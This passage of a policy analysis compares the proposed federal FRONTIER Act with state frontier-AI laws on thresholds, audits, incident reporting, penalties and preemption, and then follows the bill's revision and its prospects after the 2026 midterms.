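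|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Strictness of the framework | The company decides | Federal minimum requirements |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only after death or injury | Always reportable |
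| Compliance audit | Yearly in Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | None | Reports at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Registration | Separate filings in New York and Illinois | One yearly filing, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million per violation per day |

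The largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. The verifier would continually assess whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would see unredacted records and send its reports to the government and the company at the same time.

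This requirement, which has no equivalent in the state laws, would probably be the most expensive part of the bill. If a verifier kept eight people on the job all year at $500 an hour each, the fees would come to about $8 million. A single registration and one office for incident reports would save the company perhaps one or two employees' time and some state fees, so the largest developers would probably pay more overall. Still, $8 million is less than 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $47 billion.

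The new thresholds would also change which developers have the main duties. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would have the main federal duties, while the state laws would treat it as a small developer. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI would escape the main duties if the federal law displaced the state ones.

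Daily penalties would make violations much more expensive. In the earlier example, a company skips a promised test to release a model four weeks early and earns about $180 million. If a court counted each of the 28 days as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $28 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but that is still far less than the gain.

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. However, a state could argue that the clause does not cover duties already in force because they are not "new".

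Even if courts read the clause broadly, developers would still face several costs. The clause does not mention whistleblower protections, so California's and Illinois's would probably stand. Laws that do not single out AI developers would also stand, including the Unfair Competition Law that Attorney General Bonta used to sue OpenAI. AB 2013 would probably survive because the clause covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

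One section of the bill would have given developers a protection that Anthropic lacked during the Fable 5 dispute. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to follow set procedures, including giving notice first unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the company could apply for a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds.

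The protection has limits. The hearing could take up to 30 days from the company's application, longer than the 18 days the controls on Fable 5 lasted. The company also normally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had based his Fable 5 order on export control law, so a court might have decided that the section did not apply to it. Violating an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

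A second bill introduced that day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would add the Department of Homeland Security as another federal regulator. The department would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

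As of September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

While Congress waited, six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September, which includes outside audits. The accord is voluntary, so it displaces no state law, and the companies got no preemption in return for signing. Their agreement weakens the claim that companies can accept outside audits only if Congress first removes the state rules.

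### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act with a revised preemption clause. The act would now override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lawyers call this floor preemption. The July version was closer to ceiling preemption because it also blocked stronger state rules. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

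A federal floor would remove very little work for developers. California's 15-day deadline would presumably be replaced by the federal 72-hour deadline, which companies already have to meet in New York and Illinois from January 2027. If Illinois strengthened its audit, developers could have to undergo both that audit and the federal one. Someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". For example, a state law could have a shorter deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident, and companies might need a court to settle which one applied.

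States could reduce the overlap themselves. The July bill's incident-reporting rule would probably qualify under SB 53's provision for equally strict federal rules, since it has a shorter deadline and covers more events. Similar state provisions for frameworks and audits would let a company prepare one set of documents for the strictest government and send copies to the others.

The rewritten bill may cost developers more in other ways. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan planned to expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

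The midterm elections in November made a federal ceiling unlikely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least a 259 to 173 majority in the House and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the Kill Switch bill and will join the House leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a federal floor.

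A federal floor is not certain to pass either. In the Senate, 56 votes are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that adds duties without blocking state laws. The July version offered companies more than the November one does, but CCIA, the most prominent industry advocate of preemption, was not among the nine groups that Trahan's office quoted praising it.

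States may act first. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. Fiefia, whose Utah bill died after the White House letter, beat an incumbent senator in a Republican primary in June and will move to the state Senate.
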